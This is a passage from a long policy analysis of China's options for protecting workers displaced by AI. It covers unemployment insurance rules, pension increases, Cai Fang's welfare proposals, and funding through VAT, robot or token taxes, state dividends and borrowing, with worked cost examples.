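The state could pay part of the lost pay, as Germany does through its *Kurzarbeit* scheme when companies cut hours in a downturn. In the example, replacing half of it would cost 80,000 yuan a month, or 4,000 yuan for each job saved. German companies usually return to normal hours when orders recover, but if AI has removed the work for good, the subsidy has no natural end.

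Limits on employees' hours would also miss most flexible workers, and might encourage companies to use more of them. Platform workers, though, could share work with little loss of income. In the crowded city, 120,000 drivers each wait and drive for ten hours a day to get 12.5 orders. If they all stopped after eight hours and 20 minutes, they would work as many hours in total as the original 100,000 did. They could serve the same passengers and earn the same income, with less waiting. The limit would have to apply across all apps, and enough drivers would have to work at rush hour. China Daily reports that Chinese authorities have urged companies to set maximum working hours, but drivers can easily avoid a limit on one app by opening another.

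### How much of the growth comes from AI?

Nobody has measured how much of the growth in flexible work is due to AI. Farquharson reports only that the economists attribute the growth "partly" to AI-related displacement. China already had about 200 million flexible workers in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Since then, the property crisis has eliminated construction jobs, and manufacturers have shed workers because of tariffs, price wars and older forms of automation. AsiaOne's analysts mention AI mainly as one reason educated young people and office workers have taken up flexible work.

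The best evidence comes from a 2025 study by Liu Hang and colleagues, which Li and Wang review. When a company's exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between companies), the share of flexible workers in its labour demand was 1.13 percentage points higher. AI simplified and standardised some tasks, so companies could replace some full-time staff with cheaper flexible workers who use AI. Workers with little education, low pay and little experience were most at risk.

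By a rough calculation, AI would add about 8 million flexible jobs if exposure rose by that much at every employer and the result held for all of China's roughly 730 million workers. That is a tenth of the 80 million increase between the official figure for 2021 and the think tank's estimate for 2025. The true share could be much smaller or larger, because the study measures the jobs companies want to fill, most Chinese workers are not in companies like those it covers, and the two totals may not count the same people. The study also leaves out people like Bao Zhang, who lose a job and then sign up with an app.

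Better statistics could narrow the range. Li Zhide wants the authorities to publish how many flexible workers chose this kind of work, how many couldn't find a stable job, and how many hope to return to standard employment, along with their earnings and hours. Asking why workers left their last job would help identify those displaced by AI, although many may never have been told that AI was the reason.

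## Extending social security

A driver who stops getting orders usually can't claim unemployment benefit, because in China unemployment insurance comes with a job at a company or public institution. Office workers are more likely to have it, but the benefit replaces only a small part of their pay. Several Chinese economists want much broader protection, while others doubt that it could be in place before people lose their jobs.

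### Who can claim unemployment benefit

Under the Social Insurance Law, people qualify for unemployment benefits if they have contributed for at least a year, lost their job against their will, registered as unemployed, and are looking for work. One to five years of contributions bring up to 12 months of benefits, five to ten years up to 18 months, and ten years or more up to 24 months. Someone who accepts an employer's offer to end the contract by mutual agreement can still claim, but someone who simply resigns usually can't. Employees whose company is pressing them to leave can therefore lose these benefits if they resign before it makes such an offer.

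Provincial governments set the amount of unemployment benefit. It can't be lower than the minimum living allowance (低保, or *dibao*), a means-tested payment that tops up the incomes of poor households, and it's normally below the minimum wage. Where the minimum wage is 2,500 yuan a month and the benefit is 90% of it, an unemployed person receives 2,250 yuan, whatever they earned before. That would replace 45% of a shop assistant's wage of 5,000 yuan, but only 9% of the 25,000 yuan that Zhou earned in Hangzhou. The earlier example of AI layoffs assumed benefits worth 20% of lost wages, so layoffs of well-paid staff could reduce spending by more than in that example.

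According to a 2023 commentary from Peking University's School of Economics (北京大学经济学院), about 230 million people, or 49.1% of urban workers, had unemployment insurance at the end of 2021. The commentary describes a mismatch between coverage and risk: companies and public institutions insure most of their regular staff, who seldom lose their jobs, while migrants on contracts and flexible workers are more likely to become unemployed and less likely to be insured.

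AI may change that pattern. Caixin Global's *Preparing for the Inevitable Shock of AI* (2026) predicts that knowledge-intensive white-collar workers will bear the brunt first, and many of them have insured jobs. A larger share of people who lose work could therefore claim benefits, which would cost the fund more. Contributions fell from 3% to 1% of pay after 2015, and the fund's reserves shrank from 508 billion yuan in 2015 to 331 billion in 2021. In 2022 the fund paid 88.7 billion yuan to 10.58 million people.

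If the 70 million jobs in Citi's estimate disappeared evenly over ten years, and each worker claimed 2,250 yuan a month for a year, the benefits would cost 189 billion yuan annually. Without new contributions, the 2021 reserves would cover less than two years of these benefits. The actual cost would be lower, because some people would find work sooner and others would not qualify.

### A migrant, a graduate and a driver

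A migrant from Henan who loses a packing job in Suzhou after three years could receive 2,250 yuan a month for up to 12 months, or at most 27,000 yuan, if the employer paid contributions on the same terms as for local staff. Under the national regulations of 1999, rural migrants on contracts pay no contributions themselves and receive a one-off allowance instead of a monthly benefit, but many provinces have since moved them onto the ordinary terms. If the employer never enrolled the migrant, the fund pays nothing unless the authorities make the company correct this.

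*Dibao* is a weak substitute because people generally apply for it where they have household registration, which for this migrant is a village in Henan. In his 2024 essay on AI and employment, Cai called for changes to household registration and social welfare.

A graduate who has never had a job has made no unemployment insurance contributions and so cannot claim benefits. Living with parents usually rules out *dibao* too. A family of three with 9,000 yuan a month has 3,000 yuan per person, far above the average urban *dibao* line of about 800 yuan. In 2025, employers could receive up to 1,500 yuan from the unemployment fund for hiring a graduate who was out of work, so the fund spent money on this group only after someone had found a job.

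The third person drives for a ride-hailing app and earns 6,000 yuan a month. As of 2023, local governments had not brought flexible workers into unemployment insurance, according to Peking University's School of Economics. The driver can join the employees' pension scheme but has to pay the whole contribution. In a province where the average wage is 8,000 yuan, the minimum contribution is normally 20% of 60% of that wage, or 960 yuan a month, which is 16% of the driver's income. An employee on the same pay would contribute 480 yuan, and the employer would add 960.

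### What the guidelines add

The October guidelines would not change the outcome for the graduate, and would change little for the other two. In the fourteenth task, the General Office tells officials to "encourage and support" flexible workers to join the employees' pension scheme, but this does not make it easier for the driver to pay the 960 yuan. The labour ministry had already offered much the same encouragement in January, as Huanqiu reported.

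The wider injury pilot is more useful. Platforms pay a small contribution for each order, so couriers are insured without a labour contract. This shows that insurance can work without a conventional employer, but the pilot covers only accidents and does not compensate couriers for lost orders.

The General Office also adds AI to the risks that officials must consider in their plans to prevent mass unemployment. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's planning agency, promised to adapt social insurance to changes in jobs and working methods and to provide "safety-net" and "universal" protection. 第一财经 reported this in *密切关注人工智能对就业影响，发改委明确应对举措* (2026). Cai uses the same word for "universal" (普惠性) to describe a much larger programme, but Wang announced no new benefit.

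Farquharson reports that the growth of gig work is making broader coverage more urgent and more expensive. For example, an employee earning 8,000 yuan a month and the employer together pay 1,920 yuan in pension contributions. If that employee becomes a driver and pays the minimum, the system receives half as much. Many drivers instead join the residents' scheme, which is meant for people without a formal job and accepts contributions of a few hundred yuan a year. The state then collects less money, and the driver later receives a very small pension.

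### Cai Fang's programme

Cai's June 2026 article in *Study Times* sets out one of the fullest programmes by a prominent Chinese economist. Besides training and stronger labour institutions, the programme has four main parts, which Pekingnology summarises.

| Area | Present arrangement | Cai's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Most benefits require contributions or a means test | Lower the thresholds and cover more people |
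| Wages | Provinces set minimum wages | Move towards living wages, which cover a decent basic standard of living |
| Pensions | The residents' scheme normally requires contributions | Pay all older people an equal basic pension without conditions |
| Minimum income | *Dibao* supports households that pass a strict means test | Strengthen *dibao* by drawing on universal basic income |

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work or need it. Cai wants to use the idea to improve an existing benefit, presumably by loosening the conditions for getting and keeping it. He does not propose introducing a universal basic income outright.

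His main argument is that it is hard to decide who deserves help. In *从人工智能视角重新认识社会保障* (2025), Cai writes that the present system tries to support people in real hardship while avoiding payments to the lazy. Officials must therefore tell the two apart. In October 2026 he told the Bund Summit that AI will make it harder to know whether someone is out of work for personal reasons or because of the wider economy (第一财经, *蔡昉：AI就业冲击尚不明显，提前应对需把握关键窗口期*, 2026), so he wants protection to cover as many workers as possible.

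If a company stops hiring juniors because AI drafts its reports, a graduate it might have hired can't point to a dismissal, a former employer or even a particular lost job. A benefit that requires any of these won't cover such graduates, however generous it is.

Cai also thinks the government must intervene, because competition discourages companies from limiting the damage themselves. In *人工智能时代的社会保障* (2025), he proposes paying for the intervention on the principle of "distribute first, to help growth" (先分配，助增长). The state would spend more on people now and balance its accounts across generations, counting on AI to make the economy more productive. Cai similarly wrote in his book that fiscal balance is not a sufficient test of an inclusive system.

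This is a reasonable way to finance a temporary shock, but it carries a risk, because Cai himself expects firms to replace workers before productivity improves. If the improvement is late or small, later taxpayers will have to cover the spending. The case for spending first is therefore stronger when demand is weak, since the extra income would then put idle workers and factories to use even if AI had not yet raised productivity.

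Living wages are the hardest part to reconcile with the rest. Raising the minimum wage from 2,500 to 3,500 yuan a month would help low-paid employees, and where unemployment benefit is 90% of the minimum wage, it would rise from 2,250 to 3,150 yuan. But employers would pay 1,000 yuan more a month for each worker on the old minimum, which would give them another reason to automate. A higher minimum wage also wouldn't help self-employed drivers. A stronger *dibao* would avoid both problems because the state, not the employer, would pay for it.

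### The fear of paying too much

Li Wenlong, who heads a digital economy institute in Zhejiang, published *AI加速发展期需构建社会新平衡体系* (2026) three weeks before the guidelines. It proposes different levels of protection for different groups. People who lose their jobs to AI would get basic living support, free training and help finding work. Flexible workers would get simpler ways to join and pay into social insurance. Li warns that overly generous universal benefits breed idleness and weaken the market.

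*如何增强社会保障长期韧性* (2026), an article in the Party journal *Qiushi*, raises a related concern, drawing on the work of Zheng Gongcheng, president of the China Association of Social Security. It concedes that the present system lacks an effective way to deal with AI's impact, that its funding arrangements are incomplete and that the Social Insurance Law needs revision. But it calls on officials to guard against welfare growing faster than the country can afford, as well as gaps in protection.

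The risk of idleness depends on the benefit. An unconditional pension for a 75-year-old farmer keeps almost nobody out of the workforce. A high, long-lasting unemployment benefit might lead some people to search less hard, but a programmer with a mortgage who receives 2,250 yuan a month still has a strong reason to look for work. A longer search can also be worth paying for. The IMF's *Fiscal Policy Can Help Broaden the Gains of AI to Humanity* (2024) reports that more generous unemployment insurance can help displaced workers find jobs that suit their skills. In China, where a programmer may otherwise turn to delivery work within weeks, that would preserve skills the economy still needs.

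### Insurance against losing a job to AI

Some proposals would create a separate scheme for displaced workers. Sun's *As AI disrupts China jobs, could a dedicated insurance fund protect workers?* reports that a deputy to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, called for a pilot of special AI unemployment insurance. The deputy founded a voice-recognition company, a description that fits Liu Qingfeng of iFlytek. China Daily's *Two sessions* (2025) identifies Liu as a deputy, and he also suggested the grace period before layoffs.

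A separate fund has some advantages. Without waiting for a reform of the whole system, the government could test it in a few exposed occupations, pay more than the ordinary benefit, and learn how many people AI is displacing.

The obstacle is proving which layoffs AI caused. If the scheme relied on the employer's word, it would clash with the Beijing and Hangzhou rulings. A company that certified that AI had replaced a worker would help the worker claim insurance, but also give them evidence for an unlawful dismissal case.

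The United States had a similar difficulty with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Groups of workers had to petition the government and wait for officials to confirm that trade was the cause. AI would be harder to investigate than imports, because a firm can use it without this appearing in customs data.

Officials could avoid the question by paying a higher benefit to everyone who loses a job in an occupation exposed to AI. A translator would then qualify whether the cause was AI or a lost client. The scheme would still not cover new graduates, and a laid-off cleaner might reasonably object to receiving less than a translator.

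### The price of a higher pension

The residents' pension is the easiest part of Cai's programme to cost. About 180 million people were drawing it at the end of 2024. Giving each of them 100 yuan more a month would cost:

100 yuan × 12 months × 180 million people = 216 billion yuan a year

That is about 0.15% of GDP, and each additional million recipients adds 1.2 billion yuan. The increase would be large for many recipients, since the national minimum for the basic part of this pension was only 143 yuan a month in 2025. Retired company employees receive on average more than ten times what the residents' scheme pays. The government already funds the basic part from its budgets, so removing the contribution requirement would not need a new payment system.

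The cost will grow as the population ages. In *养老保险制度可持续性的挑战与应对* (2026), Cai cites a projection that people aged 60 and over will rise from 22.8% of the population in 2025 to 31.6% in 2035. If the number of recipients grew in proportion, the same 100 yuan would cost almost 300 billion. Cai wants pensions to depend more on productivity than on the number of contributors. This can work, but it requires large gains in productivity. If there are a third fewer workers for each pensioner, output per worker has to rise by half to pay the same pension from the same share of output.

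Cao Yuanzheng, a visiting professor at Tsinghua University, would go much further. In a September interview, *灵活就业不是新问题，社会保障需要新答案* (2026), Cao proposes closing the gap between the employees' and residents' schemes over time and suggests basic protection of, for example, 3,000 yuan a month. For the same 180 million people, that would cost 6.48 trillion yuan a year, or about 4.6% of GDP, before subtracting what they already receive. Cao also wants China to prepare early for a universal basic income. Even 100 yuan a month for 1.4 billion people would cost 1.68 trillion yuan a year, almost eight times the cost of the pension rise, and would make little difference to someone who had lost a salary.

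A higher pension does not replace a displaced worker's wage either, so a laid-off programmer would still need other help. But the pension rise looks like good value as a way to support demand. It would reach people who spend most of what they receive, and if they spent all 216 billion yuan, household consumption would rise by about 0.4%. Workers who send money to their parents could also send less and keep more of their income.

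### Would reform come in time?

Some of the economists in the Sinification survey fear that gradual reform can't offset job losses and weak demand in the near term. One, unnamed in Farquharson's key points, warns that reform could take ten to twenty years, by which time deflation could already be entrenched. On this reasoning, falling incomes and prices can reinforce each other within a few years, so protection that arrives later would have to revive spending among households and firms that had become used to caution.

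China's record on pension reform gives the warning some support. Leaders announced in 2013 that they would raise the retirement age, but the first increases took effect only in 2025, and the change will take 15 years to complete. The minimum basic pension for rural residents started at 55 yuan a month in 2009 and took 16 years to reach 143. It rose by 20 yuan in both 2024 and 2025. At that pace, reaching even 500 yuan would take about 18 more years.

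A reform already under way will make the employees' pension harder to obtain by gradually raising the minimum contribution period from 15 years to 20, starting in 2030. Someone who loses an office job at 45 and then drives for an app without contributing could miss the new threshold. Cai's proposal to lower thresholds would require the government to change the direction of its policy as well as spend money.

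Yet the same history shows that officials can act fast when they use simple payments. The rural pension went from a pilot to national coverage in about three years, though the amounts stayed small. In May 2020, during the pandemic, the authorities created a temporary allowance for insured people who had used up their unemployment benefit or did not qualify for it. It paid up to 80% of the normal benefit for up to six months, and people with less than a year of contributions could apply. Cao cites the childcare subsidy as a precedent. The government announced in July 2025 that it would pay 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three, and parents could apply within weeks without having paid into any fund.

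Several measures could therefore start within a year:

- Provinces could raise unemployment benefit, which is already in their power.
- The central government could bring back the 2020 allowance and open it to graduates with no contributions.
- Pensions could rise by 100 yuan instead of 20.
- Platforms could have to check that their workers have joined the residents' scheme and help pay for it while they work, as Cao proposes.

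The IMF adds that countries with many informal workers can use digital technology to extend social assistance to people outside the formal system. China is well placed to do this because most adults can already receive payments and prove their identity by phone.

Merging the pension schemes, rewriting the Social Insurance Law and separating benefits from household registration would take much longer, and the warning of ten to twenty years is believable for these reforms. It is much less convincing for cash support, where the government's reluctance to spend has been a bigger obstacle than the time needed to set up a payment.

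Cai's answer to the timing problem is to begin before the shock is visible. At the Bund Summit he described the present as a short quiet period that offers a rare chance to prepare. In June he had warned that the effects of AI were already unfolding and might become apparent suddenly. Yan Se (颜色), an economist who draws on the history of the Industrial Revolution, writes more bluntly in *从工业革命历史看人工智能冲击与制度回应* (2026) that the most important thing now is to "do something" and put policies into effect as soon as possible.

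The government could prepare without paying for everything at once by legislating now for higher benefits that start automatically when the labour market weakens. Some American states do something similar, extending unemployment benefit when their jobless rate passes a set level. In China, the urban unemployment rate would be a poor trigger because it misses people who fall back on gig work. A trigger based on wages, graduate hiring or the number of people leaving the employees' insurance schemes would respond sooner.

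## Taxes to pay for protection

Benefits that rise automatically when the labour market weakens would commit the government to spending more just as some of its income fell. Farquharson found proposals among the surveyed economists for closing this gap, mainly involving value-added tax (VAT), which the state charges on the difference between a company's sales and its purchases from other companies. The economists also discuss a "robot tax" on automation or the profits it brings.

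### Where the money comes from

VAT is China's largest tax. The figures below are the finance ministry's for the first ten months of 2026, as reported in 央视新闻's *财政部：今年1—10月全国一般公共预算收入195671亿元* (2026).

| Source of income | Trillion yuan | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic VAT | 6.20 | +5.3% |
| Corporate income tax | 4.15 | +5.9% |
| Individual income tax | 1.64 | +22.9% |
| Domestic excise tax | 1.39 | −3.3% |
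| Land sales (in a separate budget) | 1.85 | −25.8% |

Total tax revenue grew by 6%, about twice as fast as officials had expected. Domestic VAT provided 38% of the total. According to 第一财经's *逼近20万亿元！详解前10月全国财政数据* (2026), higher producer prices raised VAT receipts, and demand for AI computing power and advanced memory raised corporate income tax. So far, AI has probably added more to China's tax revenue than it has taken away.

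The government still spends much more than it collects. The Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026) gives a planned deficit of 5.89 trillion yuan for 2026, or about 4% of GDP. The World Bank, which combines the government's four budgets, puts the planned deficit at 8.1% of GDP.

Social insurance has its own budget, which already depends on subsidies from the government's other budgets. In 2025 the funds received 9.12 trillion yuan in premiums and 2.91 trillion in subsidies, and spent 11.14 trillion. They ended the year with a 1.46 trillion yuan surplus, but without the subsidies they would have had a deficit of almost the same size. Subsidies grew 10.8% that year, while premiums grew only 3.3%. The funds hold nearly 16 trillion yuan in reserves, enough for about 17 months of spending.

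For 2026, the central government set aside 1.25 trillion yuan for pensions and 66.7 billion for employment subsidies. Six months of training with living support for 7 million people would cost 154 billion yuan, more than twice the amount set aside for employment subsidies.

### Local duties and local income

Local governments accounted for 85% of spending in the main national budget in 2025. They spent 24.4 trillion yuan but raised only 12.2 trillion themselves. Central transfers of 10.2 trillion covered most of the difference.

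Local governments used to receive a large additional income from land sales. In the first ten months of 2026 this income fell by about 640 billion yuan, roughly twice the increase in domestic VAT revenue. They lost less usable money than that, because they spend part of their land income on compensating residents and preparing sites. But they also owed 54.8 trillion yuan at the end of 2025, compared with 41.2 trillion for the central government.

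The October guidelines leave much of the training and job-search help to local governments, while the funding they specify goes mainly to companies. Officials are to use "existing resources" (现有资源) to upgrade local job centres and set up research centres on AI and employment. The guidelines contain no new tax and no transfers to provinces that lose many jobs. A city where offices close and land sales fall would therefore have to help more people with less money of its own.

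### How one company's contributions and VAT change

Suppose a company sells services worth 1,000 to consumers and buys nothing from other firms. It then replaces workers paid 100 in wages with AI services that cost 20, as in the earlier example of AI layoffs. Employers contribute 25% of wages to social insurance and employees contribute 10%, close to the rates in many Chinese cities. VAT on these services is 6%, and the company pays the standard 25% corporate income tax.

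| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 500 | −100 |
| Employer's contributions | 150 | 125 | −25 |
| AI services | 0 | 20 | +20 |
| Profit before tax | 250 | 355 | +105 |
| **Paid to the state** | | | |
| Employer's and employees' contributions | 210 | 175 | −35 |
| VAT from the company | 60 | 58.8 | −1.2 |
| VAT from the AI supplier | 0 | 1.2 | +1.2 |
| Corporate income tax from the company | 62.5 | 88.75 | +26.25 |

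Contributions fall in proportion to wages. VAT does not change at first, because it applies to everything the company earns above its purchases, whether that goes to wages or profit. The company deducts the VAT on its AI services, and the supplier pays the same amount.

Higher corporate income tax receipts replace three-quarters of the lost contributions. But they go to the main budget, so the insurance funds recover the money only if the government raises its subsidies. Many technology companies also pay a reduced rate of 15%, and at that rate the tax would bring in about 16 instead of 26. The dismissed workers may also claim benefits.

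VAT revenue falls later, when those workers buy less. In the earlier example, they cut their spending by 56. If they would have spent all of it on goods taxed at the main 13% rate, the state loses about 6 in VAT. It also loses revenue if companies cut their prices and customers save the difference. VAT revenue would therefore be weak in the deflation that the economists fear. Higher energy prices, which the World Bank expects to be temporary, contributed a good deal to its growth in 2026.

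The effect on contributions would be manageable if job losses came slowly. Losing 1% of insured wages costs the funds roughly 90 billion yuan a year, while premiums grew by about 290 billion yuan in 2025. If the 70 million jobs in Citi's estimate disappeared over ten years, contributions would probably still grow, but more slowly, whereas they would fall if the jobs disappeared over two years.

Song Xuetao's team at the brokerage Sinolink Securities makes a broader version of this argument in *向AI征税？* (2026). AI reduces the wages, contributions and consumption on which governments depend, while taxes on capital are too small to make up the loss. The team cites the United States, where personal income and payroll taxes provided 64% of tax revenue in 2023 and corporate income tax only 8%. China is less exposed. If social insurance premiums are counted as taxes, they and individual income tax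 together provided only about 40% of its revenue in 2025, and corporate income tax about 15%.

### Building on VAT

In the key points, Farquharson describes the VAT proposal only as strengthening the state's existing reliance on VAT income, without giving a rate or naming an economist. The government could do this by raising VAT rates or by reserving part of the revenue for social security, though only raising rates would bring in new money.

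One advantage of a higher VAT is that the tax authorities already collect it from companies in almost every industry. A higher rate also would not affect the choice between workers and AI, whereas higher payroll contributions would make workers more expensive. Exporters get their VAT refunded, so a higher rate would not raise the price of Chinese goods abroad. The refund is also a weakness, because a factory that automates and exports everything it makes pays no VAT on its gains.

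A small increase in VAT could pay for a modest rise in pensions. Domestic VAT was on course to bring in about 7.2 trillion yuan in 2026. Raising residents' pensions by 100 yuan a month would cost 216 billion yuan a year, or 3% of that. If people bought the same amount as before, raising the main VAT rate from 13% to about 13.4%, and the other rates in proportion, would cover it. The 3,000-yuan pension that Cao Yuanzheng suggested would require almost doubling VAT revenue.

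The main objection is that VAT takes a larger share of income from households that spend most of what they earn. Suppose a VAT increase raises prices by 1%. A family that earns 5,000 yuan a month and spends 4,500 pays 45 yuan more, or 0.9% of its income. A family that earns 30,000 and spends 15,000 pays 150 yuan more, or 0.5% of its income. The poorer family would still gain overall if it included one pensioner who received the extra 100 yuan.

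The effect on total demand is harder to avoid. If households pay the whole 216 billion yuan through higher prices and spend 68% of their income, the average for 2025, they cut their other spending by 147 billion. If pensioners spend their whole increase, they add 216 billion. Demand rises by only 69 billion, about a third of what the same increase would add if the government borrowed the money. Some companies facing strong competition might pay the tax from their profits instead, but this would give them another reason to cut staff.

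VAT could also help with the imbalance between local governments' duties and their income. The central and local governments now split domestic VAT roughly equally. The World Bank suggests giving local governments a larger share and letting them vary the rate within limits. A larger share would move money from the central government to the local governments that need it, without raising total revenue.

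### Taxing the use of AI

People use "robot tax" to mean two different taxes. One charges companies for using AI or for replacing workers with it, and the other taxes the unusually high profits that companies earn from AI because they face little competition.

Caixin's *Former Chinese Official Proposes ‘AI Tax’ to Buffer Job Shocks* (2026) reports a proposal that sounds like the first kind. Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, told a conference in June that governments should prioritize social safety nets over more direct investment in AI, and might partly fund them with an "AI substitution tax". Jiang argued that AI can act on its own, unlike earlier technologies, which assisted people. Song's team suggests a "token tax", presumably on the small units of text and other data that AI models process.

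In 2024, Cai pointed out that replacing workers with AI has strong "externalities", costs that fall on people outside the company. Economists often recommend taxing activities with such costs so that companies take the full cost into account, but Cai used the point to argue for universal welfare instead.

The surveyed economists worry that a robot tax would discourage companies from upgrading production. Whether a tax on replacing workers would do this depends on its rate and on how much the AI costs. The next table uses the company from the earlier example, which saves 125 by replacing workers (100 in wages and 25 in contributions).

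| Cost of the AI | Company's gain with no tax | Gain with a tax of 25 | Gain with a tax of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 105 | 80 | 70 |
| 95 | 30 | 5 | −5 |
| 110 | 15 | −10 | −20 |

Neither tax stops the company from adopting AI that saves a lot of money. A tax of 25, equal to the employer's lost contributions, stops only AI that costs more than the wages it replaces, which the company would otherwise buy just to avoid contributions. A tax of 35 would replace all the lost contributions but also block AI that costs slightly less than the wages. The objection is therefore right about high rates but much weaker for low ones.

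Collecting the tax would be harder. As with special AI unemployment insurance, officials would have to determine which job losses AI had caused, but under the tax, employers would save money by denying that AI was the cause.

A token tax would avoid these disputes, but it would also fall on a doctor who uses AI to check a diagnosis and replaces nobody. It would raise little money, because AI is much cheaper than the labour it replaces. The government would have to tax AI services that cost 20 at 175% to recover contributions of 35, and users would then have a strong reason to run models on their own computers or find untaxed suppliers.

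### Taxing monopoly profits

The robot tax in the Sinification survey is of the second kind, aimed at monopoly profits. Bloomberg Law's *China Must Prevent Mass Job Cuts From AI, Policy Adviser Says* (2025) reports a less specific version from Shan Zhiguang, a researcher at a think tank under China's planning agency. In September 2025, Shan mentioned a robot tax, an idea scholars in China and elsewhere had raised, as a possible way to move companies' gains from AI to disadvantaged workers. His description could fit either kind of tax.

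In theory, a tax on monopoly profits need not discourage upgrading. If an AI supplier makes the most profit by charging 20, that price is still the most profitable after a 30% tax on its excess profit, so its customers pay the same as before. A factory that makes only an ordinary profit from using AI owes no tax.

The profits tax could still discourage companies from developing AI. Suppose an investor puts 100 into each of ten AI projects. Nine return nothing and the tenth returns 1,200, so the investor makes 200 overall. A 30% tax on the successful project's profit of 1,100 would take 330 and leave the investor with a loss of 130. If the investor could deduct the failures, the tax would be only 60. The objection therefore applies to a profits tax that doesn't let investors deduct their losses, while a tax on AI use can discourage some upgrading even when it is well designed.

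Some proposals blur this distinction. The *Economic Daily* commentary *向“AI员工”征税？* (2026) notes that most ideas for taxing AI concern companies or capital, and cites experts who want higher corporate income tax for AI companies and their suppliers. Such a tax would also apply to companies with ordinary profits. Song's team would start with a wider reform of capital taxes and use AI and token taxes only as a supplement. This order seems better because it doesn't require officials to define an AI company.

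A tax on monopoly profits might raise little in its first years. Many Chinese AI businesses compete fiercely on price, and most AI microdramas lose money. Makers of memory and computing equipment earn more, but partly because of shortages that may not last. A simpler first step would be to withdraw the reduced 15% income tax rate from the most profitable AI companies.

### State companies, public funds and borrowing

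State-owned companies pay part of their profits to the government. In 2025 these payments rose by 25.8% to 855 billion yuan, mainly because the State Council approved taking a larger share of profits from centrally owned companies. Payments from these central companies alone rose by about 165 billion yuan, enough to cover three-quarters of the 100-yuan pension increase.

The World Bank recommends spending more of these dividends on social security. But governments already moved 574 billion yuan from this source into their main budgets in 2025. Reassigning that money would leave less for other spending, so new benefits would require a further increase in the share of profits paid as dividends.

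Song's team also proposes state shareholdings and a public wealth fund, which would give the public a share of AI companies' gains without waiting for tax revenue. The team cites the "Trump accounts" in the United States, which build up savings for children, as one example of governments exploring this approach. A fund would take a long time to become useful, because at an annual return of 4% it would need 5.4 trillion yuan to cover the pension increase of 216 billion yuan a year. China's state investment funds already support AI companies, but the General Office has not reserved any of their returns for displaced workers.

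Central government borrowing would be faster and, as the VAT comparison suggests, would support demand more. It would also fit Cai's principle of distributing first and balancing the accounts across generations. The World Bank sees room for more central borrowing but expects total government debt to rise from 71% of GDP in 2025 to 84% in 2028. Borrowing therefore suits temporary unemployment benefits better than a permanent pension increase, which would eventually need its own source of revenue.

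The government could also spend less on construction. Capital projects take up 43% of China's public spending, compared with an average of 13.5% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The World Bank cites an estimate that doubling residents' pensions would cost 0.6% of GDP, after allowing for lower spending on poverty relief for older people and for stronger consumption. Shifting about 4% of capital spending to pensions would pay for that.

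Spending in 2026 has already moved slightly in this direction. In the first ten months, social security and employment spending rose by 4.8% while transport spending fell by 5.2%. But part of the decline in construction spending came from falling land income, which left local governments with less to spend overall. They could use the savings for better benefits only if the central government replaced some of the lost income.
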